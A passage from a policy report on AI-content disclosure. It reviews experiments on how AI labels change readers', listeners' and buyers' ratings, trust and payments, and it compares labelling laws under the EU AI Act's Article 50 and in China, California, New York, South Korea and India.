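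In every experiment that measured authenticity, readers rated the AI-labelled work as less authentic, and this accounted statistically for its lower overall rating. However, the same readers gave both ratings, so some may have called a story inauthentic because they disliked it. The experiments ended in June 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), a later and much smaller experiment, found no reliable penalty for naming an AI as the author. Each of 254 readers read one of two 200-word stories written by Anthropic's Claude, credited to a human writer, to Claude or to no one. On a seven-point scale that combined creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend, the stories averaged 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with no name.

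With only around 80 readers in each group, gaps of that size could easily arise by chance. The true gap could be anywhere from 0.64 points in the human writer's favour to 0.24 points in Claude's. These results do not contradict the larger study, because a 6.2% fall from 4.72 would be about 0.29 points, which is within that range.

Readers typically guessed that the story had taken 148 minutes to write when the author line gave the human name, and six minutes when it gave Claude's. Readers who imagined more work also enjoyed the story more. This fits an older finding that people judge quality partly by apparent effort, though readers may also have assumed that a story they enjoyed had taken longer to write.

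The gap was larger for poetry. Chen and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Porter and Machery in which 466 people rated ten poems under one of two labels. Those who saw a well-known poet's name rated the poems 0.81 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who believed an AI program had written them. Some of that difference may come from respect for the poet, which an ordinary self-published author would not receive.

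### Music, and what happens when the labels are wrong

Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, used AI to generate 76 instrumental pieces in styles from swing to doom metal and played 18 of them to each of 178 listeners. They told one group that AI had composed the music and another that it came from film soundtracks. A third group was told to expect both human and AI music and had to guess which was which. The average liking score, out of five, was 2.88 with the AI label, 3.18 with the soundtrack label and 2.87 in the group that had to guess.

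AI-labelled music therefore scored lower than music labelled as a soundtrack, but no lower than unlabelled music. However, the instructions had primed the guessing group to suspect AI, unlike ordinary listeners who come across an unlabelled song. The soundtrack label may also have added appeal by suggesting a film scene.

When Stammer and colleagues adjusted for each listener's personality, tastes and attitude to AI, the gap between the AI and soundtrack labels shrank from 0.30 to 0.21 points and could be due to chance. They conclude that attitudes to AI largely drove the difference, but this goes too far. Random assignment should already have spread attitudes evenly across the groups, and the plausible range for the adjusted gap, −0.02 to 0.43, includes the original 0.30. The choice of generator mattered more than the label, with or without the adjustment, since listeners rated pieces from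 Suno 0.59 points higher than pieces from Stable Audio.

Swapping the labels is another way to separate the effect of a label from the quality of the music. *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri, 2026) reports an experiment in which 152 listeners heard a calm pair of tracks and an upbeat pair. Suno had generated one track in each pair, and a producer at a wellness-music company had composed the other. One group saw correct labels, one saw reversed labels and one saw no labels.

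| Labels | Preferred the AI track, calm pair | Preferred the AI track, upbeat pair | Found the human track more effective, both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 41% | 37% | 61% |
| Reversed | 72% | 50% | 53% |
| None | 69% | 39% | 63% |

Listeners preferred the AI tracks significantly more often when they thought a person had composed them. Their judgement of which track made them feel calmer or more upbeat changed less, and that change could be due to chance. The study used only two pairs of tracks, so the percentages depend heavily on the particular music. The researchers also had to warn listeners that some labels might be wrong, which probably weakened the label's effect.

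### Trust in the person who discloses

A label can also reduce trust in the seller. In *The transparency dilemma*, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann report 13 experiments in which people who disclosed their AI use earned less trust than people who did not. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that the experiments had more than 5,000 participants in total. Clients placed 20% less trust in graphic designers who disclosed AI use, and investors placed 18% less trust in firms whose advertisements disclosed it. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, even among people who often used AI themselves.

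In a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann examine why disclosing AI use lowers trust. After a disclosure, participants thought the person's way of working was less typical, doubted the person's commitment, and saw the result as a less genuine expression of that person's own judgement. All three impressions were associated with lower trust. They matter a good deal to a client who commissions a portrait and has to rely on the artist for weeks, but probably less to someone who buys a stock picture from a stranger.

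Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use, for example with a detector. Wu and colleagues assume the same in their model, described in the first section. Even so, disclosing is better for a seller only if exposure is likely enough. If exposure harms the seller 1.5 times as much as disclosure, the chance of exposure must be above two in three, according to the inequality in that section.

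### Payments with real money

In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of survey respondents said they would pay more for human work, but this is easy to say when nobody is going to charge them. An experiment can test such answers by having people spend money they would otherwise keep.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown, and stopped it partway through. Half the readers believed that Brown had written the story, and the researchers told the rest that ChatGPT had. To read the ending, readers could offer up to 50 cents of their bonus or up to six minutes of typing work.

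Readers who knew ChatGPT wrote the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower. (A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one reader's score and the average.) But they offered 0.2 cents (1.1%) less money and 1.7% less work, and both differences could easily be due to chance. Afterwards, 36.6% of all participants said they would pay more for human writing. Within that group, the ChatGPT label lowered ratings by half a standard deviation but made no detectable difference to what people offered.

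The lower ratings and the steady payments may be compatible. Readers who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more on average. At that rate, a 0.28 standard deviation fall in ratings would reduce the average offer by about 1.3 cents, or 7%. The published statistics imply a margin of error of roughly two cents, so the experiment could easily have missed a 1.3-cent fall. It does rule out a large fall in payment among people who had already started the story.

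Raj and colleagues ran a simpler test with 864 people, who could give up a ten-cent bonus to read another piece of writing. The AI label had no detectable effect on that choice. The label did not reliably lower ratings in that experiment either, so the result does not show that people will pay for work they rate lower because of the label.

### A market for computer games

The most thorough test with real money is a small market for computer games. *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports three linked studies with 1,025 participants and more than 1,600 games. In the first, 296 people each designed three games. They started from a plain black-and-white game, such as a version of Pong, and had three rounds of messages to tell an AI coding agent how to improve it. In the second, 180 professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, did the same.

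Other games had no human designer. A language model wrote a single set of instructions for the same coding agent, which then built the game. Neither AI tested the result or got a second attempt.

Participants from the first study then became buyers, and a third study added 549 people who only bought. Buyers tried each game and stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play it for at least a minute instead of the plain version. A computer then drew a random price. If a buyer offered 40 cents and the draw was 25, the buyer paid 25 cents and played the improved game. If the draw was 60, the buyer paid nothing and played the plain one. Buyers do best under this method by stating their true maximum, because a higher bid could make them pay more than the game is worth to them and a lower one could lose them the game at a price they would have accepted.

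Buyers in the first study offered an average of 47 cents for AI-designed games and 37 cents for human-designed ones. In the third, they also offered more for AI games than for those by professionals, though the gap was smaller. Buyers found the AI games more creative, more fun and more polished. But before seeing the AI's idea, amateur designers had predicted that their own games would fetch nine cents more than the AI's, and professionals had predicted 17 cents more.

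The researchers told some buyers whether a human or an AI had designed each game and withheld this from the others. Across the studies, AI-designed games fetched 6.8 cents more than human-designed ones when their origin was hidden and 6.0 cents more when it was disclosed. The 0.8-cent difference was not statistically significant. Buyers had noticed the labels, since those in the third study correctly recalled them for 92.8% of games. Buyers who saw no labels could not tell which games were designed by AI, and put the chance of a human designer at 59.3% for AI-designed games and 58.2% for human-designed ones.

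Telling some buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no detectable difference either. In Abel and Johnson's experiment, 63.9% of people who said they would pay more for human writing gave writers' livelihoods as a reason. Caring about creators' incomes may not be enough to change what people pay for a minute of entertainment.

Buyers in the experiment paid cents for a minute of play, so the result may not carry over to a $30 game or a novel that takes a week to read. Conlon and Schwardmann doubt how far it extends to music or books, where a few stars earn much of the money. The result is also less precise than the two similar figures suggest. Judging by the published p-value, disclosure could have reduced the AI games' lead by as much as seven cents or increased it by as much as five.

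The human designers also used AI, and buyers who saw labels knew it. Raj and colleagues found that readers marked down a story written "using an AI model" as much as one written by an AI alone. If game buyers react the same way, the label would have lowered the price of both kinds of game without changing the gap between them. The experiment therefore shows that buyers did not pay extra for a human directing the AI, but not what they would pay for a game made without AI, which is the kind a human-made certificate covers.

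LeeYouk summarises a study in which detailed disclosures of AI use in news did reduce both trust and subscriptions. News may be a special case, because its readers pay for accuracy and cannot easily check it themselves.

### Why people mark a work down and still pay for it

People give up nothing when they rate a work, so they can use the rating to express disapproval of AI in general. In Stammer and colleagues' study, some listeners' comments did not mention the music they heard and only objected to AI-generated music or its effect on artists. The same people may put their own enjoyment first when they have to give up money or miss the end of a story.

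Abel and Johnson's readers were already partway through the story when they made an offer, and Conlon and Schwardmann's buyers had to try each game first. On Steam or in the Kindle store, a shopper who dislikes AI can skip a labelled work without opening the sample, and these experiments cannot measure those lost customers. Such skipping could help explain why Game Oracle found about half as many reviews for Steam games with an AI disclosure, though differences in quality could also explain the gap.

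People may react more strongly to a label when they compare two works directly. Suppose a reader would score one novel 7.1 out of ten and another 7.0, and the two cost the same. If an AI label lowers the first novel's score to 6.9, a fall of less than 3%, the reader buys the other one. In Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri's experiment, the labelled groups compared two tracks with opposite labels, and the group with reversed labels chose the AI tracks much more often than the group with correct labels. Conlon and Schwardmann's buyers priced each game against the plain version and never chose between a human game and an AI game. Real shops put rival works next to each other, so a small fall in ratings could cause a larger fall in sales.

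The effect of an AI label probably also depends on what people want from the work. Conlon and Schwardmann cite earlier research which found that people prefer human to robotic labour more strongly when they buy things for their symbolic value. Stammer and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which an AI label lowered liking for classical music but not for electronic music. Listeners in their own study often said that AI music lacked a human touch, while others thought it would work well as background for studying. By this reasoning, the penalty should be largest for poetry or a singer's personal songs and smallest for relaxation tracks and one-minute games. That is plausible, but Abel and Johnson found no fall in payment even for literary fiction.

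Buyers also differ in how they react to a label, and averages hide this. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, readers who disliked AI were less willing to recommend a story under Claude's name than under a human name, while readers who liked AI showed no such gap. A seller whose audience dislikes AI could therefore lose many customers over a label that barely affects the average shopper.

### What happens to works without a label

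When readers have no reason to think about AI, they seem to assume that a person wrote what they are reading. Todasco and Cesare's readers typically guessed that the story with no author line took 75 minutes to write, about half the 148 minutes for the human name but about 12 times the six minutes for Claude. If each reader assumed either a human or an AI author, those guesses would fit about 78% assuming a human. (The calculation uses the logarithms of the times because a few readers guessed very long ones.) A seller of AI-written work who omits the label would thus get most of the credit for effort that a human writer gets.

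The result changes when people expect that a work might be AI-generated. Stammer and colleagues' guessing group knew that some of the music might be, and liked it no more than listeners who believed that all of it was. Suspicion is not the only possible cause, because guessing may itself make listening less enjoyable. But Dibia describes a similar "Replicant Effect" in writing, in which people trust AI-written text less when they believe the texts around them are a mix of AI and human writing.

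Human creators can lose from this suspicion. In Conlon and Schwardmann's third study, people had designed 75% of the games, but buyers who saw no labels put the chance of a human designer at only about 58%. The buyers knew the pool was mixed but not in what proportion. The human designers lost no money, because buyers did not pay extra for human design. If buyers did pay extra, the same doubt would reduce human creators' earnings.

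Labels on some works can also give the others too much credibility, as warnings do in the "implied truth effect" described in the first section. LeeYouk summarises a related experiment in which labels on AI images made people less likely to believe false news claims that those images illustrated. But the labels also made people more willing to believe false claims next to human-made pictures and more doubtful of true claims next to labelled AI ones. Participants used the label to judge whether a claim was true, although it only showed how the picture was made.

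### Liking a picture and believing that a person made it

Buyers also guess who made an unlabelled work, and their guess is closely tied to how much they like it. Chen and colleagues analysed the AI Art Turing Test, a 2024 online quiz in which 11,123 people judged whether a human had made each of 50 pictures and then named their favourite. AI had generated 26 of the pictures.

People judged their own favourite human-made 76.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% when everyone else judged the same pictures. After allowing for how human each picture looked in general and how readily each person answered "human", the gap was 22.1 percentage points. It was about the same for AI-made favourites as for human-made ones, and it appeared for all 50 pictures.

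This could be because liking a picture makes people believe a human made it, because that belief makes them like it, or both. Some pictures may also give a particular viewer a sense of intention that raises both liking and belief. Participants named their favourite after making all their guesses, so some may have chosen from the pictures they had already decided were made by humans. To establish the cause, researchers would have to randomly vary either liking or belief, for instance by telling some viewers who had made the picture. Label experiments do this and show that belief can affect liking, but they do not show how much of the 22.1 points comes from that effect.

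Among quiz participants with the most negative opinion of AI art, 47% had an AI-generated favourite, and 80% of that group thought a human had made it. An honest label would therefore disappoint some of the buyers who care most. Nobody in the quiz paid for a picture, so the results cannot show whether people would still have bought their favourite after learning that it was AI-generated.

### What the wording changes

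Most marketplace rules distinguish AI-generated from AI-assisted work, but readers may not. In Raj and colleagues' experiment with prize-winning stories, the label "written by an AI model" lowered a story's appeal by 0.393 points, and "written by a participant using an AI model" lowered it by 0.390. An author who used a chatbot for a few paragraphs could lose as much appeal from a general "AI-assisted" label as a seller who generated the whole book. However, the experiment's label did not specify how much the AI had done, so readers may have assumed it wrote the whole story. LeeYouk cites research on news headlines by Altay and Gilardi that linked scepticism about AI labels to the assumption that AI had done everything.

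More specific wording might correct that assumption, but it does not remove the penalty. Schilke and Reimann tried softer disclosures, including that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed the output. Trust still fell each time, according to Ober. The reported results do not show whether it fell less than after a plain disclosure, which a seller would need to know to word a label.

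The reason for using AI can make some difference to how people react. LeeYouk describes a study by Li and Lu in which news organisations explained why they had used a generated picture. People reacted better when the purpose was to protect someone's privacy than when it was to save money, though they still trusted the organisation less than if it had used a photograph. A game studio might do better by explaining that AI translation let it release the game in a language it could not otherwise afford, but no experiment described here has tested that.

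A label can warn of a risk as well as describe how something was made. LeeYouk cites work by Wittenberg and colleagues that compared labels describing how a post was made with labels warning that it might mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts, but a label that only mentioned AI had little effect on whether people intended to engage with them. A warning about deception makes sense for a faked news photograph, but on an openly fictional novel it would wrongly suggest that the author had done something harmful.

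Longer disclosures have drawbacks too. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) compared different levels of detail about AI use in news articles. Not every disclosure reduced trust. About two-thirds of participants preferred detailed disclosures, and most of those who preferred a single line wanted the option of seeing more. A shop could follow these preferences with a short label that expands to explain what the AI did.

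Some people miss even a prominent label. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, 43 of 300 participants could not correctly recall the author information they had seen minutes earlier, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. Online shoppers have more to look at and less reason to read carefully, so a disclosure at the bottom of a product page may affect sales less than these experiments suggest.

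## Laws that require AI content to be marked or disclosed

Most of the labelling rules described so far are policies that companies can change at any time, as Valve did in January 2026. Governments have now added legal duties, backed by penalties. Lawmakers were mainly concerned with faked speeches, fraud and invented news, and their laws cover novels, songs and games unevenly.

The most detailed of these laws is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act. It gives separate duties to "providers", the companies that put AI systems on the market, and "deployers", who use those systems professionally. OpenAI, for example, is a provider. A self-published novelist who sells books written with ChatGPT is a deployer, even if they live in the United States, because the Act also applies when people use an AI system's output in the EU. A shop that only sells the finished book is neither a provider nor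 a deployer.

### The mark that toolmakers add

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act, reproduced with its latest amendments by Osborne Clarke (2026), requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can recognise them as AI output. The marks must be effective, robust, reliable and compatible with other systems, as far as this is technically feasible. The duty covers fiction as well as factual content such as news reports.

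The duty does not cover standard editing or changes that leave the user's material substantially the same. In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) treats grammar correction, red-eye removal and text translation as exempt. Rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning must be marked. Amazon's rule for Kindle authors covers machine translations but not human drafts that a chatbot has restyled, which is the reverse of the Commission's approach.

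Content that a game generates live and never stores can also go unmarked if marking is not technically feasible and players know that an AI is producing it. The Commission gives notices inside the game or at the start of a session as examples of how to tell players, so a disclosure on Steam's store page may not be enough.

In June 2026, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that fills in the technical detail. According to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), toolmakers that sign the code agree to use several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata. Another section covers the labels that deployers show to people. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the toolmakers that have signed.

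Signing the code does not prove that a company complies with the law, and the Council of the EU (2026) describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". But regulators will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and may reduce fines for those that do. A company that does not sign must show that its own measures are adequate, for example by comparing them with the code's.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amended the AI Act in July, postponed only the marking duty, and only for generators already on the market, until 2 December 2026. That deadline passed this week, so all of Article 50 now applies. The next section covers whether the marks last until a work reaches a buyer.

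### The label that people must see

Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose the use of AI in deepfakes and in text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, audio recording or video that resembles existing people, things, places or events and that someone could wrongly take to be genuine or true.

The Commission reads "existing" broadly, so a picture can be a deepfake if it shows someone who could plausibly exist, even if no such person does. Pictures of flying humans or dragons are not deepfakes, because they cannot mislead. A scene is also probably not a deepfake if its intended audience does not expect it to be real, as with a computer-generated background in a film.

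A deepfake must have a label that people can see or hear without special software. The toolmaker's hidden mark is not enough, nor is a notice buried in terms of use or under layers of menus. Makers of evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works must still disclose a deepfake, but can do so in a way that does not spoil the work. For example, a film with a digitally de-aged actor might carry a notice at the start instead of a caption in every scene.

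Different rules apply to text. The Commission lists AI-generated fantasy novels among works that need no label, because they do not inform the public on matters of public interest. It says an AI-generated, self-published book on climate change that no competent person has reviewed does need a label.

The climate book's author could avoid the label if someone with relevant knowledge reviewed the substance of the text, including its facts, and a person or company took legal responsibility for publishing it. A spellcheck or a quick look at the manuscript does not count as a review. If an AI makes substantive changes after the review, the exemption lapses. The Commission also wants the responsible party's identity and contact details to be easy to find, which would be difficult for a seller who works under 21 pen names.

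### Four products under Article 50

Applied to the products in the earlier sections, these rules give the following results:

| Product | Hidden mark from the toolmaker | Label that people can see or hear |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written romance novel | Required | Not for the text, possibly for the cover |
| Audiobook in a cloned voice | Required | Probably not, if the credits already identify the replica |
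| AI song | Required | A light label if it imitates a real artist, otherwise uncertain |
| AI-illustrated game | Required | Not for invented scenery, but a light label for realistic copies of real people |

The romance novel falls outside the text rule for the same reason as the fantasy novel, so its author would not have to disclose the prose even if AI generated every word, but might have to disclose the cover. A generated photograph of an embracing couple resembles people who could exist, and a reader might take them for real models. The author could reply that nobody expects a romance cover to document anything. If a regulator disagreed, the lighter duty would probably apply, and a line on the copyright page or in the product description might satisfy it.

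The audiobook's credits determine whether it counts as a deepfake. The Commission says that replicating a voice for fictional characters in audiobooks is not a deepfake "when there is no deception as to the identity of the narrators". A credit such as "Jane Smith's voice replica" prevents that deception, so no further label is necessary. If a shop shortens the credit to "Jane Smith", listeners will believe that she read the book, and the recording could count as a deepfake. The duty to disclose falls on the publisher because it used the AI system, even if the shop removed the words.

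The Commission mentions only fictional characters in its example, so the status of a cloned voice reading a biography is less certain. The status of a generic synthetic voice credited as "Amir" is even less clear. On the Commission's reading, the voice can resemble a person without copying anyone, because Amir could plausibly exist. A publisher could object that the Act refers to "existing persons" and that Amir is not one.

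The Commission counts AI songs "resembling the individual style of existing artists" as deepfakes that qualify for the lighter duty. This is open to challenge, because a style is not obviously a person, object, place or event. A song that clones a famous singer is the clearest case, because the Commission treats a person's voice and performances as part of the person. An album of relaxing piano music generated with Suno is the least clear case, since it imitates nobody. The argument for labelling it would be stronger if the uploader invented a pianist and wrote a biography for the album page, because the Commission's definition of authenticity includes whether real people took part.

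Under EU law, a video game needs a visible AI label only in unusual cases. The Commission says that AI-generated forests and castles are not deepfakes, but it would require a label for realistic simulations of real people, such as footballers in a sports game. Valve's disclosure rule also covers forests and castles, so buyers on Steam learn far more about AI images than EU law requires.

Article 50 also does not guarantee that buyers learn about the use of AI before they pay. It requires disclosure by a person's first exposure to the content, so a spoken notice at the start of an audiobook would be early enough. Buyers would hear that notice before paying only if they played a sample that included it. Other EU law forbids sellers from misleading consumers but does not specifically require an AI label.

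### Where the Commission and the industry disagree

While the guidelines were in draft, European media companies objected that the definition of a deepfake was too broad. ACT's *Joint Letter To EVP Virkkunen AI Labelling and Transparency Guidelines* (2026) argued that the Commission was judging content by its effect on the most easily misled viewer instead of an average one. The signatories expected "systemic over-labelling" of plainly fictitious works.

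The final guidelines partly meet this objection by excluding unrealistic scenes and minor changes, such as removing a passer-by from a picture. But the Commission kept its audience test. If children, elderly people or others with little knowledge of AI are likely to see a work, it can be a deepfake even if most adults would not believe it. A photorealistic game for teenagers might therefore need a label that a game for adults with the same pictures would not.

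The law firm Reed Smith says many deployers waited for the final guidelines before deciding what to do, partly because the earlier drafts defined deepfakes so broadly. They still do not have a definitive answer, because neither the guidelines nor the code is binding, as the law firm Paul, Weiss points out. A court could decide that "existing persons" means people who actually exist, which would remove many synthetic narrators, singers and cover models from the law's scope.

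### What a breach costs in the EU

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two. A publisher with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, and one with a turnover of €40,000 up to €1,200.

The lower ceiling protects small sellers from ruin but weakens the deterrent. If a label would cost the small publisher €500 in lost sales, the inequality in the first section implies that disclosure pays only when the chance of a fine exceeds €500 / €1,200, or 42%. Authorities are unlikely to catch that many small sellers. Repeated fines, or removal from a shop, would make concealment more expensive.

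National market surveillance authorities enforce most of Article 50, and anyone who suspects a breach, such as a rival novelist or a listener, can complain to them. There is no useful enforcement record yet because the duty to label deepfakes is only four months old, and makers of existing generators have had to mark their output for only three days.

The best early indicator is the number of organisations that have signed the code. Around 190 had done so by the end of July, about half of them small or recently founded. The signatures show that companies are willing to promise compliance, but not how many of their works or tools carry the right labels. Signatories are also probably more conscientious than other companies.

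Pictures, songs and videos that people generated before 2 August 2026 need no label, even if they are still on sale. Much of Adobe Stock's AI collection and many of the AI songs on Deezer are older than that. The Commission encourages holders of unlabelled deepfakes to label them, but does not expect them to audit whole catalogues. It also encourages platforms to preserve toolmakers' marks and show users the information they contain. Article 50 does not require an ordinary shop to do either.

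### China makes platforms look

Other countries divide the work between toolmakers, sellers and platforms in different ways. The statutes and rules themselves give these answers:

| Law | Who has duties | Works covered | What people must see or hear | What software must be able to read | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, since September 2025 | Toolmakers, platforms and uploaders | Text, pictures, audio, video and virtual scenes | A visible or audible label | Metadata that identifies the toolmaker | Set by other laws |
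| California, since August 2026 | Large toolmakers, and large platforms from January 2027 | Pictures, audio and video | A label that users of the tool can choose to add | A hidden disclosure in every file | $5,000 per violation, counted daily |
| New York, since June 2026 | Advertisers | Advertisements with synthetic performers | A conspicuous notice | Nothing | $1,000, then $5,000 for each later violation |
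| South Korea, since January 2026 | Companies that offer AI products or services | Output of generative AI | A label, and a clear notice on realistic fakes | A hidden mark can replace some visible labels | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| India, since February 2026 | Toolmakers and platforms | Realistic audio and pictures | A prominent label | Permanent metadata | Loss of a platform's legal immunity |

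China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content go furthest, requiring both a visible label on AI content that could confuse the public and a hidden one in the file's metadata. A national standard specifies how the visible labels must look. On a picture, the height of the lettering must be at least 5% of the picture's shortest side. For an e-book cover 1,600 pixels wide and 2,560 high, the minimum would be 80 pixels, large enough to read on a shop's page but small beside the title.

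Platforms that distribute content must check every file's metadata and then choose between three notices:

| What the platform finds | What it tells the public |
|---|---|
| A hidden label in the metadata | The content is AI-generated |
| No hidden label, but the uploader declares AI use | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated |

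This arrangement combines three of the sources of labels described in the first section: the toolmaker, the seller and the detector. It also shows readers how strong the evidence is, which Deezer's single tag and a yes-or-no box on an upload form cannot do. But the word "suspected" is damaging beside a human musician's song, and the measures set no maximum false positive rate for the software that triggers it.

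Under China's measures, uploaders must declare AI content, and nobody may maliciously remove, alter or forge a label. Toolmakers can supply output without the visible label if a user asks, but they must explain the user's duty to label the content, and they must keep a record for at least six months. The measures contain no general exemption for fiction or art, so an AI-written romance could need a label in China but not in the EU.

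The large Chinese platforms WeChat, Douyin, Weibo and Xiaohongshu introduced labelling functions or new rules for uploaders when the measures took effect. Their announcements do not show what share of AI content now carries a label.

South Korea's AI Basic Act places its duties on companies that offer AI products or services, so it doesn't apply to a novelist who merely uses a chatbot. Like the EU, South Korea allows a less intrusive notice for artistic works. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so there is little evidence yet of whether the penalties deter anyone.

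India, like China, makes platforms check whether content is synthetic. Social media services with more than five million registered users in the country must ask uploaders whether a post is synthetic, use technical tools to verify the answer and label synthetic posts. The rules cover realistic audio and pictures but not novels. An earlier draft would have made the label fill at least 10% of a picture or the first 10% of a recording, which is an hour of a ten-hour audiobook. The government dropped the fixed size from the final rules.

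### California marks the file, New York marks the advertisement

The United States has no federal law that requires companies to disclose AI-generated advertising, according to *Amazon посилює боротьбу з використанням продавцями ШІ зображень* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a CNBC report. States have written their own disclosure laws.

California's AI Transparency Act applies to companies whose AI generators have more than a million monthly users. These companies must put a hidden disclosure in every picture, recording or video their system generates, giving the company's name, the system and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also offer a free tool that checks whether their system made a file, and give users the option of adding a visible label. The Act doesn't cover text.

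The Act was due to start in January 2026, and some accounts still give that date. An October 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the start to 2 August 2026. It also added duties for large platforms, which from 1 January 2027 must check the files they distribute for provenance metadata, let users inspect it and not knowingly remove it. Duties for makers of cameras and other recording devices begin in 2028.

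The platform duties could matter a good deal on social media, where the audit described in the first section found labels on only 61% of marked test uploads, but they may do much less in creative marketplaces. They apply to social media, file-sharing and mass messaging services and to search engines with more than two million monthly users. Amazon's Kindle store and Steam do not obviously fit any of these categories. The Act also exempts services that offer only games, films or television made by someone other than their users. California's law will therefore probably not lead to new labels for buyers of AI-written novels or AI-illustrated games.

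New York's law is narrower and requires a visible notice. Advertisers must disclose that an advertisement contains a "synthetic performer" if they know it does. A synthetic performer is a computer-generated figure that looks like a real person but not like anyone in particular. The law exempts advertisements for films, games and similar works if the performer is used in the same way in the work itself. This exemption suits a game trailer better than a romance novel's cover, because the cover models don't appear in the text.

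In July 2026, about a month after the law took effect, Amazon told outside sellers to label product images and videos containing AI-generated people. Сизов reports that sellers must add particular keywords to a file's metadata before uploading it. The rule also covers "A+" content, the extra pictures and videos lower down a product page. It does not apply to characters from television, films or games, or to AI-altered pictures of real people.

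Amazon said it would add an indicator to listings "where possible", but the criteria for showing it are unclear. The indicator goes further than Amazon's Kindle declaration, which readers never see. Shoppers may now learn that a person in a product image is synthetic, but not that an AI wrote a novel. This difference follows the law, since New York regulates such images in advertisements, while no American statute described here covers AI-written novels.

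Amazon's new label depends on sellers adding a keyword to their AI-generated pictures. If a seller omits it, by mistake or on purpose, the picture looks the same as an honest competitor's photograph. New York's $1,000 fine for a first violation is modest for a company with a large advertising budget, though it would hurt a small one.

### How influencers treated a similar duty

EU consumer law has long required people who are paid to promote products on social media to disclose it. Their compliance gives some idea of what happens when a law relies on sellers to label their own content. In a check published in February 2024, the European Commission and consumer authorities in 22 member states, Norway and Iceland examined the posts of 576 influencers. Of these, 97% published commercial content, but only 20% systematically disclosed that it was advertising.

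The platforms had made compliance easy. Instagram's "paid partnership" label, for instance, takes a few taps to add. Yet 38% of the influencers did not use such labels and instead chose vaguer words, such as "collaboration", or just thanked the brand. The authorities marked 358 of the 576 influencers, or 62%, for further investigation.

The authorities chose whom to check, so the 20% may not represent all influencers. The figure also includes only those who disclosed systematically, and many of the others presumably disclosed some of the time. Even so, the posts were public, the authorities knew the names of the people who made them, and the duty to disclose was not new.

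Undisclosed AI use should be harder to police than undisclosed advertising. An undisclosed advertisement often shows the product and names the brand, and the payment leaves a record. An AI-written chapter may contain no evidence of AI use that a reader could identify. But a shop can ask every seller about AI on the upload form and refuse the work until they answer, while influencers usually face no such question. A compulsory question would prompt sellers who forget or do not know the rule, but it would not stop those willing to lie.

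### Objections to a legal duty

The constitutional objection is strongest in the United States, where the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, a state can require advertisers to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is not unduly burdensome. Novels, music and games have stronger protection than advertisements, so a law that made a novelist print "written with AI" on the cover would be harder to defend than New York's law on synthetic performers in advertisements.

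The size of a required label can decide whether a law survives a court challenge. In 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes, which required even parodies to carry a notice as large as the largest text in the video. For the satirist who sued, the notice would have filled the whole screen. A line in a book's product details, where shops already list the narrator and publisher, would interfere with the work far less. A state could also require the maker of an AI tool to mark the file, as California does, without requiring anything of the artist. A shop that chooses to adopt a labelling rule does not raise the constitutional problem, because the First Amendment restrains governments.

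Supporters can also point out that buyers who care about human work cannot reliably recognise it by looking more closely. The typical participant in the picture quiz that Chen and colleagues analysed identified only 60% of the works correctly. This supports some kind of disclosure, but it doesn't show that governments should require it, since a voluntary certificate could serve the same buyers.

Small creators have a different complaint, which is that working out whether the law requires a label can take much longer than typing one. The Commission repeatedly leaves the decision to a "case-by-case assessment" by the deployer. A film studio can ask its lawyers whether a synthetic face would mislead the foreseeable audience, but an illustrator who sells $5 downloads cannot afford legal advice and may label everything to be safe or ignore the law.

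The EU's lower fines for small companies reduce the penalty for a mistake, but these companies still have to work out how to comply. A short official list of answers for common products would help more. Existing examples already cover fantasy novels, audiobook voices and game scenery. The Commission could add cover photographs, invented narrators and instrumental music, about which sellers now have to guess. Shops could also build the questions into their upload forms, so that an author answers "Does the cover show a realistic person?" instead of interpreting Article 50.

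The previous section's finding that readers marked down AI-assisted stories as much as AI-written ones supports the media companies' worry about trivial uses. The exceptions for standard editing and minor changes prevent the most absurd cases, such as a label for removing red-eye, but they do not help an author whose use of AI is real but small. China's three notices differ by how sure the platform is that a work is AI-generated, and the EU's lighter duty changes how prominently a work must disclose a deepfake. None of the laws described here requires a label to state how much of the work an AI made.

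## Whether marks in the file survive until the work is sold

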